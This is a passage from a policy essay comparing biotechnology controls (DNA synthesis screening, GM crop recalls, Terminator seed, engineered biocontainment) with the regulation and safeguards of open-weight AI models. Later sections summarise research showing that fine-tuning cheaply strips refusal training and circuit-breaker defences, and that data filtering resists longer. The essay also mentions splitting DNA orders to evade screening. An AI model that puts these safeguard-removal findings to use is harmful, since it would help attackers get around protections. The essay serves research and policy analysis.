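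2. A supplier that wants certification uses tested software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. It also verifies its customers and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. The screening service reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
4. Scientists with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. New machines must refuse any job that a tested screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

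A scientist who breaks the rules can immediately lose funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution. These penalties give a university far more reason to supervise its staff than an unmonitored clause in a material transfer agreement does.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also worries that an attacker could get around the 50-letter minimum by ordering many shorter pieces from different suppliers and joining them. 王 (2026) reports his concern in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that benchtop machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising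 it from scratch. Drew Endy, who helped write the OpenMTA, nevertheless welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, though he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole US market, and NTI wants Congress to combine them. The British government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a draft Biotech Act that includes a legal duty to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US rules to influence practice elsewhere because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

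### Who looks after a GM trait when its patents expire

Crop approvals need continuing work because the EU's ten-year approvals need renewal and other importing countries occasionally ask for new data. While a trait is under patent, its owner has a good commercial reason to do this work. After the patents expire, anyone can sell the trait, and each seller would prefer somebody else to pay for this work.

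Growing a crop that lacks approval abroad can be expensive. In 2013 China began rejecting shipments of US maize that contained a Syngenta trait it had not yet approved. American farmers sued Syngenta over the fall in prices, and the company agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle. Before the Roundup Ready soybean patents ran out, Roger McEowen, an agricultural lawyer at Iowa State University, warned in *Expiring Biotech Patents* that farmers would plant generic varieties that lacked approval abroad, potentially disrupting billions of dollars in trade. Grain from many farms goes into the same silos and ships, so one farmer's unapproved harvest can put a whole cargo at risk.

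The American seed and biotechnology industries wrote two contracts, together called the AgAccord, to deal with this. The first, on access and approvals, took effect in 2012, and ten companies had signed it by 2015, according to Seed World. A patent holder that signs must announce the expiry of its last patent on an event three years ahead and give others access to the event when the patent ends. Foreign approvals can cost millions of dollars to maintain, and the patent holder must also say whether it will pay for them itself, share the cost with other companies or stop maintaining them.

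The second contract would have let the original owner charge for its regulatory data, the studies that regulators rely on when they renew an approval. Too few companies had signed by 2015 for it to take effect. The data do not become public when a patent expires, so a small breeder that wanted to keep an abandoned event legal in Europe might have to buy the studies or repeat them.

Monsanto chose to pay for the Roundup Ready 1 approvals until 2021, so free seed still depended on its former owner for access to export markets. Farmers who saved seed contributed nothing to the cost. The AgAccord does not guarantee that anyone will take over the approvals, but three years' notice gives breeders and grain traders time to find a replacement or stop planting the crop.

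No comparable arrangement exists for open weights. A developer can lose interest in a model a few months after release while thousands of companies still use it. Someone should then collect reports of security flaws, warn users about them and say when the model is no longer safe to rely on. Developers could promise to do this for a fixed period and to give notice before they stop. Keeping that promise would cost far less than maintaining crop approvals, though it would not oblige users to act on the warnings.

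### Duties on developers before release

Regulators can refuse to approve a GM crop, but the laws on AI models mostly require developers to assess risks and publish or report what they find, rather than get approval first.

| Law or policy | Models covered | Main duties | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data; above 10²⁵ training operations, also risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Exempt from the documentation duties if the licence is free and open source and the model poses no "systemic risk" |
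| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report on each new model; developers with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar models from large developers | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No exemption |
| White House framework of August 2026 | Closed US models with leading hacking abilities | Voluntary government testing before release | US open-weight models exempt |

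The European exemption depends on the wording of a model's licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence restricts use or requires large users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3 and Ergo would probably not qualify because their developers want payment from large hosting firms. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is under the MIT licence, could qualify if it fell below the systemic risk threshold. Above that threshold, a permissive licence does not remove any duties.

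A rough calculation shows how much the thresholds matter. Training a language model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters. Suppose that Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example:

6 × 55 billion × 40 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

Ergo would then be just above the European threshold and at about an eighth of the Californian one. It would need to train on about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, although later rounds of training also count towards the total. A leading open model that activates only a small share of its parameters can therefore fall outside the state laws. Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to measure before release, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

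Most fine-tuning also falls outside these laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Incident reporting is also harder for open weights, because a developer cannot report misuse that it never sees. The duty to assess risks before release is more useful, since at that point the developer still has the only copy.

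New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor brought the law close to California's, which has no such ban.

### The federal exemption for open weights

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that created a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to certain models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions whether the system is really voluntary, because the government could threaten export controls against a company that declined.

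The White House showed companies the details of its AI review framework on 4 August. Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities have to be tested, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) (roughly, "White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"). American open-weight models are exempt for now, but the government may add them if their abilities increase sharply. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) complained that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

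There are some good reasons for the exemption. Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so testing them gives officials early warning of what open models will do a few months later. Open releases also bring wide benefits, and delays are harder on small developers. But testing an open-weight model is useful mainly before anyone has downloaded it, because the release can't be undone afterwards. If officials test only one kind of model in advance, there is a good case for testing open-weight models.

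Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That is the more consistent position. Testing does not commit the government to stopping a release. It also need not cause a long delay, since Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

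A compulsory licence to publish model weights would face a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts have in some cases treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system regardless. A law on pathogen samples doesn't raise this problem because the samples are not speech.

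### Where export controls can act

Export controls let a government bar companies from sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad without permission. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

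Such controls are poorly suited to published weights. US export rules exclude much "published" information, as another Lawfare article explains in connection with biology. The one American rule written for weights, in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the most advanced models, but it covered only closed ones, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced it. In August 2025 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The Commerce Department formally removed the rule in November 2026.

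Export controls can have a large effect on a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By the end of the month the department had authorised access for selected partners, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether access to a hosted model counts as an export at all.

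No such order could have switched off GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer published its weights the same month. Shutdowns like this one lead foreign governments to prefer models they can download.

Computing power is a more promising chokepoint. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Before the rule took effect on 19 November, Chinese companies could use chips abroad that they were not allowed to import.

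The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H200 chip rates just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. A developer needs far more than that to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Eight H200s, about 1% of the limit, have enough memory for the smallest version of Ergo. The rule may therefore slow the training of the next Chinese open-weight model but will hardly affect anyone running an existing one.

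*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that both governments were considering more direct measures in July 2026. The United States seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. China was weighing export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open-weight models. A Chinese restriction would affect future releases more, because it would apply to developers before publication, while an Entity List designation does not in itself stop an American from downloading a Chinese model.

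Commercial rivalry explains much of this. Uren says the American plan is meant to protect investment in US models, and Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which the supplier profits from accompanying products. Measures with that purpose sort models by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. An article on Just Security adds that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities, and would do little about misuse at home.

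### Hosting sites and cloud companies

*Responsibility follows control*, a post on the software blog dri.es, distinguishes what each party can influence when a model's weights are public. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The hosting site controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on files and who may download them. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the model can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval.

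Dividing responsibility this way is sensible, but hosting sites are a weak checkpoint against determined misuse. A DNA company can review and refuse each order for a new sequence, whereas a hosting site sees only one download, which gives the user all of the model's capabilities before they have done anything wrong.

Cloud companies deal with their customers for longer, because running a model takes computing power every day. A cloud service that sells answers from Kimi or Ergo can read requests, look for misuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that rents out bare machines normally does not look at what customers run on them, and many businesses would object if it did, but it can still identify its customers and respond to complaints. An attacker can avoid cloud companies by buying a server or running a smaller model on a home computer.

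### What DNA screening can and cannot do about weights

DNA screening works the same way whether a customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook. It would also stop someone who had fine-tuned away all of a model's refusals, because the synthesis company doesn't rely on them. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the voluntary American scheme that the new policy replaced, already presented screening as a way to manage risks from AI. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA synthesis companies in signing an open letter in June 2026 that called for compulsory screening.

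The legal duty proposed in the letter is convenient for AI developers, since it would fall on other companies but reduce the danger from the developers' products. The proposal is still right, because a few dozen synthesis companies are much easier to supervise than millions of people with downloaded models.

According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen, and nine in ten of those recognise a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would then fail 72% of the time. In the invented figures used earlier for marginal risk, the biological harm from a frontier model's release would fall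 from $50 million a year to $14 million.

An attacker who tried five suppliers at random would have about an 81% chance of finding one that shipped the order, unless an earlier refusal led to an investigation. This makes the new American policy's reporting duty important. It also explains why Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

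Past screening fell far short of these targets. In 2023 researchers in Esvelt's group, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI protein design models could rewrite toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After software companies improved their products, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. NTI wants the law to require tests against AI-designed sequences. Screening can therefore keep up with some advances in AI, but only if somebody pays for constant testing.

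Hacking has no comparable checkpoint because the attacker does not have to buy anything physical. A biological design is harmless text until someone turns it into molecules, but a computer can run an attack program immediately, and the internet carries it to the target. Nobody along the way has the job of reading each program and asking why the sender wants to use it.

Some controls act later. Companies can fix their software, monitor their networks and keep backups. Cryptocurrency exchanges that check their customers can make ransom money harder to spend. Potential victims run most of these defences, so their quality varies widely. In the same invented figures, even perfect DNA screening would not reduce the model's $20 million of harm from hacking.

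### Recalling seed, plasmids and weights

StarLink was a maize variety engineered to kill insects. In 1998 the EPA approved it for animal feed but not for human food, because the agency could not rule out that the insecticidal protein would cause allergies. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled more than 300 products, and Aventis, which sold the seed, gave up its approval and bought back grain. Health officials tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible. Traces of StarLink remained in the food supply for years, and US regulators did not advise grain companies to stop testing for it until 2008.

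The recall largely succeeded because StarLink was easy to detect and hard to propagate. A cheap test could detect the protein in a truckload of grain. StarLink was a hybrid, so farmers bought new seed each year, and the supply ended when Aventis stopped selling it. The company also had the money to compensate farmers and could not easily deny that the maize was its own.

Creeping bentgrass, a grass for golf courses, had none of those advantages. Scotts, a lawn care company, and Monsanto made a version that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, and grew about 400 acres of it in central Oregon. Government scientists reported in 2004 that its pollen had fertilised grass up to 13 miles away. The Department of Agriculture later fined Scotts $500,000 for failing to contain it. In 2010 botanists found the grass in irrigation ditches near the border between Oregon and Idaho, where it had spread from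 other fields. The plant lives for years, has tiny seeds that wind and water carry, and survives glyphosate, which people would normally use to kill it. In January 2017 the department lifted its restrictions on the grass, which was still growing wild. Scotts had agreed not to sell it.

| Released material | How it spreads | What can stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize | Mostly through seed sales and mixed grain | Ending sales, testing and buying back grain | Very little after about eight years |
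| GM bentgrass | By itself, through seed and pollen | Finding and killing each plant | Wild populations |
| A shared plasmid | When scientists grow and share it | Ending shipments and contacting known recipients | Samples in freezers, and the published sequence |
| Open weights | When people copy the file | Removing the official copy and asking hosts to remove others | Any number of perfect private copies |

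A repository that stops shipping a plasmid can write to the laboratories that already received it. Addgene had sent more than 950,000 plasmids to over 6,400 institutions by 2018, and most of those institutions would presumably cooperate with a safety warning. But the repository could not make them search their freezers, or warn laboratories missing from its records. These gaps hardly matter for an ordinary plasmid, but they are why pathogen laws have to control who obtains a dangerous agent in the first place.

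Withdrawing a model works less well. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but users had already saved the files and soon posted copies.

Bentgrass is in one respect harder to recall than weights, because it reproduces on its own. A file spreads only when somebody copies it, and a model does nothing unless somebody runs it. But an inspector can see and test a patch of grass, and the grass takes years to cross a county. A private copy of a model can reach another continent in hours and leave nothing for an inspector to find. Newer models will eventually make an old one less attractive to attackers, and software fixes will block some of the attacks it could help with, but the old weights will still contain whatever dangerous knowledge they had at release.

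The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For a closed model, the order could end access within hours. For open weights, it could remove the official download, and hospitals and banks in Europe would probably delete their copies on legal advice. It would not affect people who had saved the files anonymously.

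## Safeguards built into the seed or the weights

A limit built into an organism or a model is present in every copy and does not depend on a court or an inspector. Plant scientists patented one for crops in 1998, and microbiologists have since built much stricter ones into bacteria. AI developers want similar limits for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released, but they have to plan for people who will try to remove those limits.

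### Terminator seed

Genetic use restriction means engineering a plant so that farmers cannot reuse its seed, or one of its traits, without the seller's help. The most notorious version, which opponents named Terminator, belonged jointly to the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, then the world's largest cotton seed company. Their patent, *Control of plant gene expression* (Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, 1998), describes a four-step method.

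1. Engineers give the plant a toxin gene that can switch on only late in a seed's development, and put a stretch of DNA in the way so that it stays off. They add a second gene for an enzyme that can cut out this block, and a third that keeps the enzyme gene silent.
2. The company multiplies the seed for as many generations as it likes. The block stays in place, so the seed is fertile.
3. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that stops the third gene from working. The plant now makes the enzyme, which cuts out the block.
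4. The farmer's crop grows normally, but the toxin kills the embryos in the new seeds as they mature. The farmer can sell the harvest but cannot sow it.

The owners wanted Terminator to protect their property where the law did not. Murray Robinson, president of Delta and Pine Land, expected it to matter most in countries "where patent laws are weak or non-existent", according to ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998). The group, a Canadian campaign organisation then called RAFI, objected that up to 1.4 billion poor farmers relied on seed they had saved or exchanged with neighbours. It cited some estimates that even in the southern United States, farmers planted up to half of soybean fields with saved seed. Terminator would have enforced the ban on replanting that Monsanto was then enforcing with contracts, lawsuits and private detectives.

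Sterile seed could also have helped to contain engineered genes, for example by slowing the spread of the GM bentgrass in Oregon. The barrier would have been imperfect, because any seed the chemical did not reach would grow into a fertile plant. Pollen from a treated crop could also have killed some of the seed in a neighbour's field.

In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, recommended that governments approve neither field tests nor sales of seeds containing genetic use restriction technologies until scientists had studied the risks. The recommendation, reprinted in the Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, is usually called a moratorium, though it only says what governments "should" do. RAFI thought it too weak, and ETC Group (2000) accused a minority of delegates from rich countries of abdicating their responsibility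 for food security. The United States, which co-owned the patent, had not ratified the treaty.

In 2006 the treaty's members returned to the subject with a draft decision that would have let governments assess each product separately. Malaysia, speaking for a large group of developing countries, asked for that paragraph to be deleted because of the danger to traditional seed saving, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006). At the close of the meeting, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that members had rejected case-by-case assessment and reaffirmed the moratorium. India and Brazil have banned the technology by law. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seed, and no company has ever sold it.

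### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Biocontainment means engineering an organism so that it cannot survive outside its intended environment. The simplest method is to delete a gene the organism needs to make a nutrient, then supply that nutrient in the laboratory, but the organism may find the nutrient elsewhere. Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015), in *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*, made *E. coli* bacteria that could not produce the vitamin biotin. Without added biotin, the bacteria died in a medium with carefully controlled ingredients but grew in media based on blood and soil.

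In 2015, teams at Yale and Harvard solved this problem by making *E. coli* depend on an amino acid that does not exist in nature. Harvard Medical School's *Biological safety lock for genetically modified organisms* describes their studies as the first to use a synthetic nutrient in this way. The Harvard team's paper, *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues, 2015), explains the method.

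Cells read genes three letters at a time. Most triplets specify one of the twenty standard amino acids, from which cells build proteins, and three are stop signals that mark the end of a protein. The team started with a bacterial strain in which earlier researchers had replaced every copy of one stop signal with another, which left the first triplet unused. They added machinery that made this triplet specify a bulky synthetic amino acid called bipA. Then they used a computer to redesign enzymes the bacterium needs to survive, so that only bipA would properly fill a space in each enzyme's core. If the bacterium runs out of bipA, it puts a natural amino acid there instead. The enzyme then folds badly, the cell breaks it down, and the cell stops growing.

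Researchers measure durability as an escape frequency, the share of cells that form colonies without the required chemical. Early versions of the Harvard strain produced a few escapees. The team sequenced their genomes and found that many had lost part of the clean-up machinery, so the badly folded enzymes lasted long enough to keep the cell alive. The team then made it harder for the cell to fill the space with natural amino acids. It saw no escapees from the two best strains in 14 days, using a test that could have detected 2.2 per trillion cells.

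Gallagher and colleagues layered several safeguards that each depended on synthetic chemicals. Later work has extended containment to other organisms. *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* (Hoffmann and Cai, 2024) describes yeast that needs the hormone estradiol to keep an essential protein intact.

| Organism and safeguard | Escape frequency | Source |
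|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* that needs a natural nutrient | About 9 per billion cells after 7 days | Mandell and colleagues |
| *E. coli* with one essential gene under the control of synthetic chemicals | About 1 per million | Gallagher and colleagues |
| *E. coli* with several layered safeguards | Below 1.3 per trillion | Gallagher and colleagues |
| *E. coli* that needs bipA | None seen in 14 days; below 2.2 per trillion | Mandell and colleagues |
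| Yeast that needs estradiol | Below 1 per 100 million | Hoffmann and Cai |

The US National Institutes of Health recommends a limit of one escapee per 100 million cells. A litre of dense bacterial culture contains roughly a trillion cells, so a strain at that limit could produce 10,000 escapees per litre. The best 2015 strains would produce about two at most. A 100,000-litre factory tank could still contain 200,000 escapees. The published result does not rule this out, because a test on a few hundred billion cells cannot show that the true rate is zero.

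Newer systems are often easier to build but no stricter. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports 18 strains that depend on theophylline, a cheap drug, with measured escape frequencies between about 2 and 29 per million. Most of these figures were at the test's detection limit, so the true rates may be lower. Other researchers are trying to contain the plasmid itself, which matters for shared genetic parts because bacteria can pass plasmids to one another.

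Nearly all this evidence comes from laboratories. *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* describes a laboratory test of one recoded *E. coli* strain in conditions that closely imitated fresh water. The strain competed poorly with the native microbes and did not readily pass on its engineered DNA. These results are encouraging, but ordinary laboratory *E. coli* also does badly in rivers, and the paper calls real environments under-studied.

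### Training a model to refuse

The most common safeguard in a language model is refusal training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This changes the weights so that the model refuses dangerous requests, but it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

Testers first measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones. For open weights, they also have to fine-tune the model and measure again. Fine-tuning intended to remove refusals generally succeeds, and researchers have known since 2023 that even harmless training data can weaken them. A company that adapts an open model to answer questions about its own products may therefore weaken this safeguard without noticing.

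### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Several research groups have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train the model on two collections of text, one harmless and one about the dangerous subject. They preserve the model's internal activity on the harmless text and make its activity on the dangerous text as different as possible from what it was before. The model's answers then become incoherent when the subject comes up. Developers can add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's internal activity to provoke bad answers and train it to resist.

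Researchers usually measure durability by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore the suppressed ability. Each step adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and finds that attackers could consistently undo these methods within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. It suggests that such training hides knowledge without removing it, so a little more training uncovers it.

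### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would be safer if it never learned dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full dataset for one model and, for the others, versions from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

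The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a second stage, a small language model trained to tell worrying papers from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents didn't need the second stage, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document that would have reached it, about 8% of the main training data.

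They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

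The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Ten thousand steps take little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which someone could rent for roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to get, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. They also point out that nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

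The filtered models could also answer correctly when the researchers gave them a relevant passage, much as the bacteria that could not make biotin grew once soil supplied it. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This weakness may matter less than it first appears, because an attacker who can find the right passage has less need of a model to explain it. It matters more for a capable model that can search for papers and combine what it finds.

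Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Other researchers removed abusive text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model can produce abuse without special knowledge. On that reasoning, filtering should suit biology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is also ordinary programming. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro tests this at a much larger scale, but the test is useful only if outsiders can measure how long the effect lasts.

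The experiment was careful but used small models. None could hold a conversation, and all were weaker than other open models of their size. A model with a trillion parameters might infer more of the missing material from what remained. The team's attacks also show only the minimum that a determined attacker could achieve.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute applied the same idea to its DNA model, Evo 2. Arc trained the model on roughly nine trillion letters of genetic sequence, including viruses that infect bacteria, but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

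Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a sequence, so Arc checked the effect of the exclusion by measuring how well the model predicted the excluded viruses. It predicted them badly, and it was close to useless at judging how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses. Arc warned that further training might overcome the exclusion, and the BioRiskEval tests later confirmed this. Wei and colleagues, who built those tests, also found that the model's internal activity already contained some useful information about the viruses, presumably because related biology remained in the rest of the data.

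The exclusion is probably easier to reverse than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, because many viral genomes are in public databases and nobody has to pay experts to assemble them. The exclusion still prevents Evo 2 from helping casual users with human viruses, and it doesn't affect most other users. Researchers who study those viruses for vaccines lose a tool, though some of them have the skill to restore the ability.

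### What the 2026 evidence adds

Researchers cannot yet rank these safeguards reliably. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. It provides a shared set of tests and reports the results of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A defence that looks durable in its inventors' paper can now be tested against attacks they did not choose.

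*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make to a model. Users can fine-tune a model, edit particular weights, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and a safeguard that survives one change may not survive another.

Most developers have published no evidence about their own models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release. O'Brien and colleagues had found that several large developers said they filtered their training data, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

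### Chance mutation and deliberate removal

Engineers of contained bacteria have to guard against random mutations, and the cells that escape are usually in poor health. Escapees from the Harvard team's strain with two redesigned enzymes grew slowly and soon lost out to ordinary *E. coli*. In one of Gallagher and colleagues' experiments, the share of escapees fell a hundredfold in 60 hours when they competed with normal bacteria. Engineers can also add a second safeguard that fails for different reasons, so one cell is very unlikely to escape both.

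A skilled engineer who had a strain and the published paper could remove the safeguard, because the two best Harvard strains differ from their parent by only 32 and 49 letters of DNA. Buying bipA to keep the strain alive would be even simpler. This hardly matters, because *E. coli* without any safeguard is easy to obtain, and the researchers were trying to prevent accidents. Terminator's designers, by contrast, wanted to restrict farmers, who cannot re-engineer seeds themselves.

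Weight safeguards have to withstand people with computers, time and a copy they can practise on in private. Those people can also share their results. Suppose that 1,000 people try independently to remove a safeguard and each has a 1% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

If someone removes a model's safeguards and uploads the altered copy, everyone else can skip the work. The altered copy isn't weakened the way an escaped bacterium is, and the people who want it will choose it over the original. The failure rate per attempt is therefore of little use for weights, though it is the right measure for bacteria. It is more useful to know how much the cheapest successful attack costs, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere for less.

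By that measure, filtering is worth doing for biology because it adds little to the cost of training and replaces an easy attack with one that needs good data and some expertise. Refusal training is worth keeping for ordinary users who never alter the model. Neither safeguard would justify releasing a model that would be unacceptably dangerous without it.

### Who benefits from a built-in limit

Seed activists fought built-in restrictions because they stopped farmers from saving seed, a lawful and ancient practice, for the benefit of the seed's owner. In AI, some supporters of openness ask for built-in restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build safeguards into open-weight models, and argues that these responsibilities "must be embraced as part of the openness itself". A developer can more easily defend publishing a model that cannot explain how to make a pathogen.

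The two positions are consistent if the objection is to what a particular limit prevents, not to all limits. Terminator prevented replanting, which nearly every farmer might want to do. Evo 2's exclusion prevents work on a narrow set of viruses, but users can still copy, study and adapt the model for almost everything else.

But the same techniques could also serve owners. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* notes that containment might also protect a company's proprietary strains, since a thief would need the synthetic nutrient to grow them. If researchers found a way to make weights resist all fine-tuning, a developer could use it to stop AI Singapore from adding Thai or a rival from building a better product, and could describe this as safety. This use would be much closer to Terminator seeds. Outsiders can tell a safety restriction from a commercial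 one only if developers publish which subjects they have restricted and let independent testers check that nothing else is restricted.

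## Release arrangements between open and closed

A developer can give outsiders much of what they want from a model without publishing its weights for everyone. It can send the weights to selected laboratories, publish only the models that pass a safety test, wait before publishing, or share everything except the weights. Biology has a version of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the recipient signs | What someone checks | Main way it fails |
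|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository with a standard agreement | The developer or the repository | A master agreement once, then a letter for each transfer | The recipient's identity and security | One recipient leaks a copy |
| Tiers by hazard | Whoever sets the threshold and runs the tests | Nothing for the safest models, a no-sharing contract for the most dangerous | The model, then the user | The tests miss an ability, or an approved user causes harm |
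| Delayed release | Usually the developer | An ordinary open licence, once the weights are out | Whether defences have improved | The date arrives before the defences do |
| Release of other components | The developer, for each component | Terms of service for hosted access, licences for code and data | How people use the hosted model | Outsiders rebuild the model, or see too little to study it |

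### One agreement for many transfers

Kahl and colleagues explain that an institution signs the OpenMTA master agreement once and cannot edit its text. An implementing letter then documents each transfer. Nobody has to review the terms again, and the letters show where each sample went.

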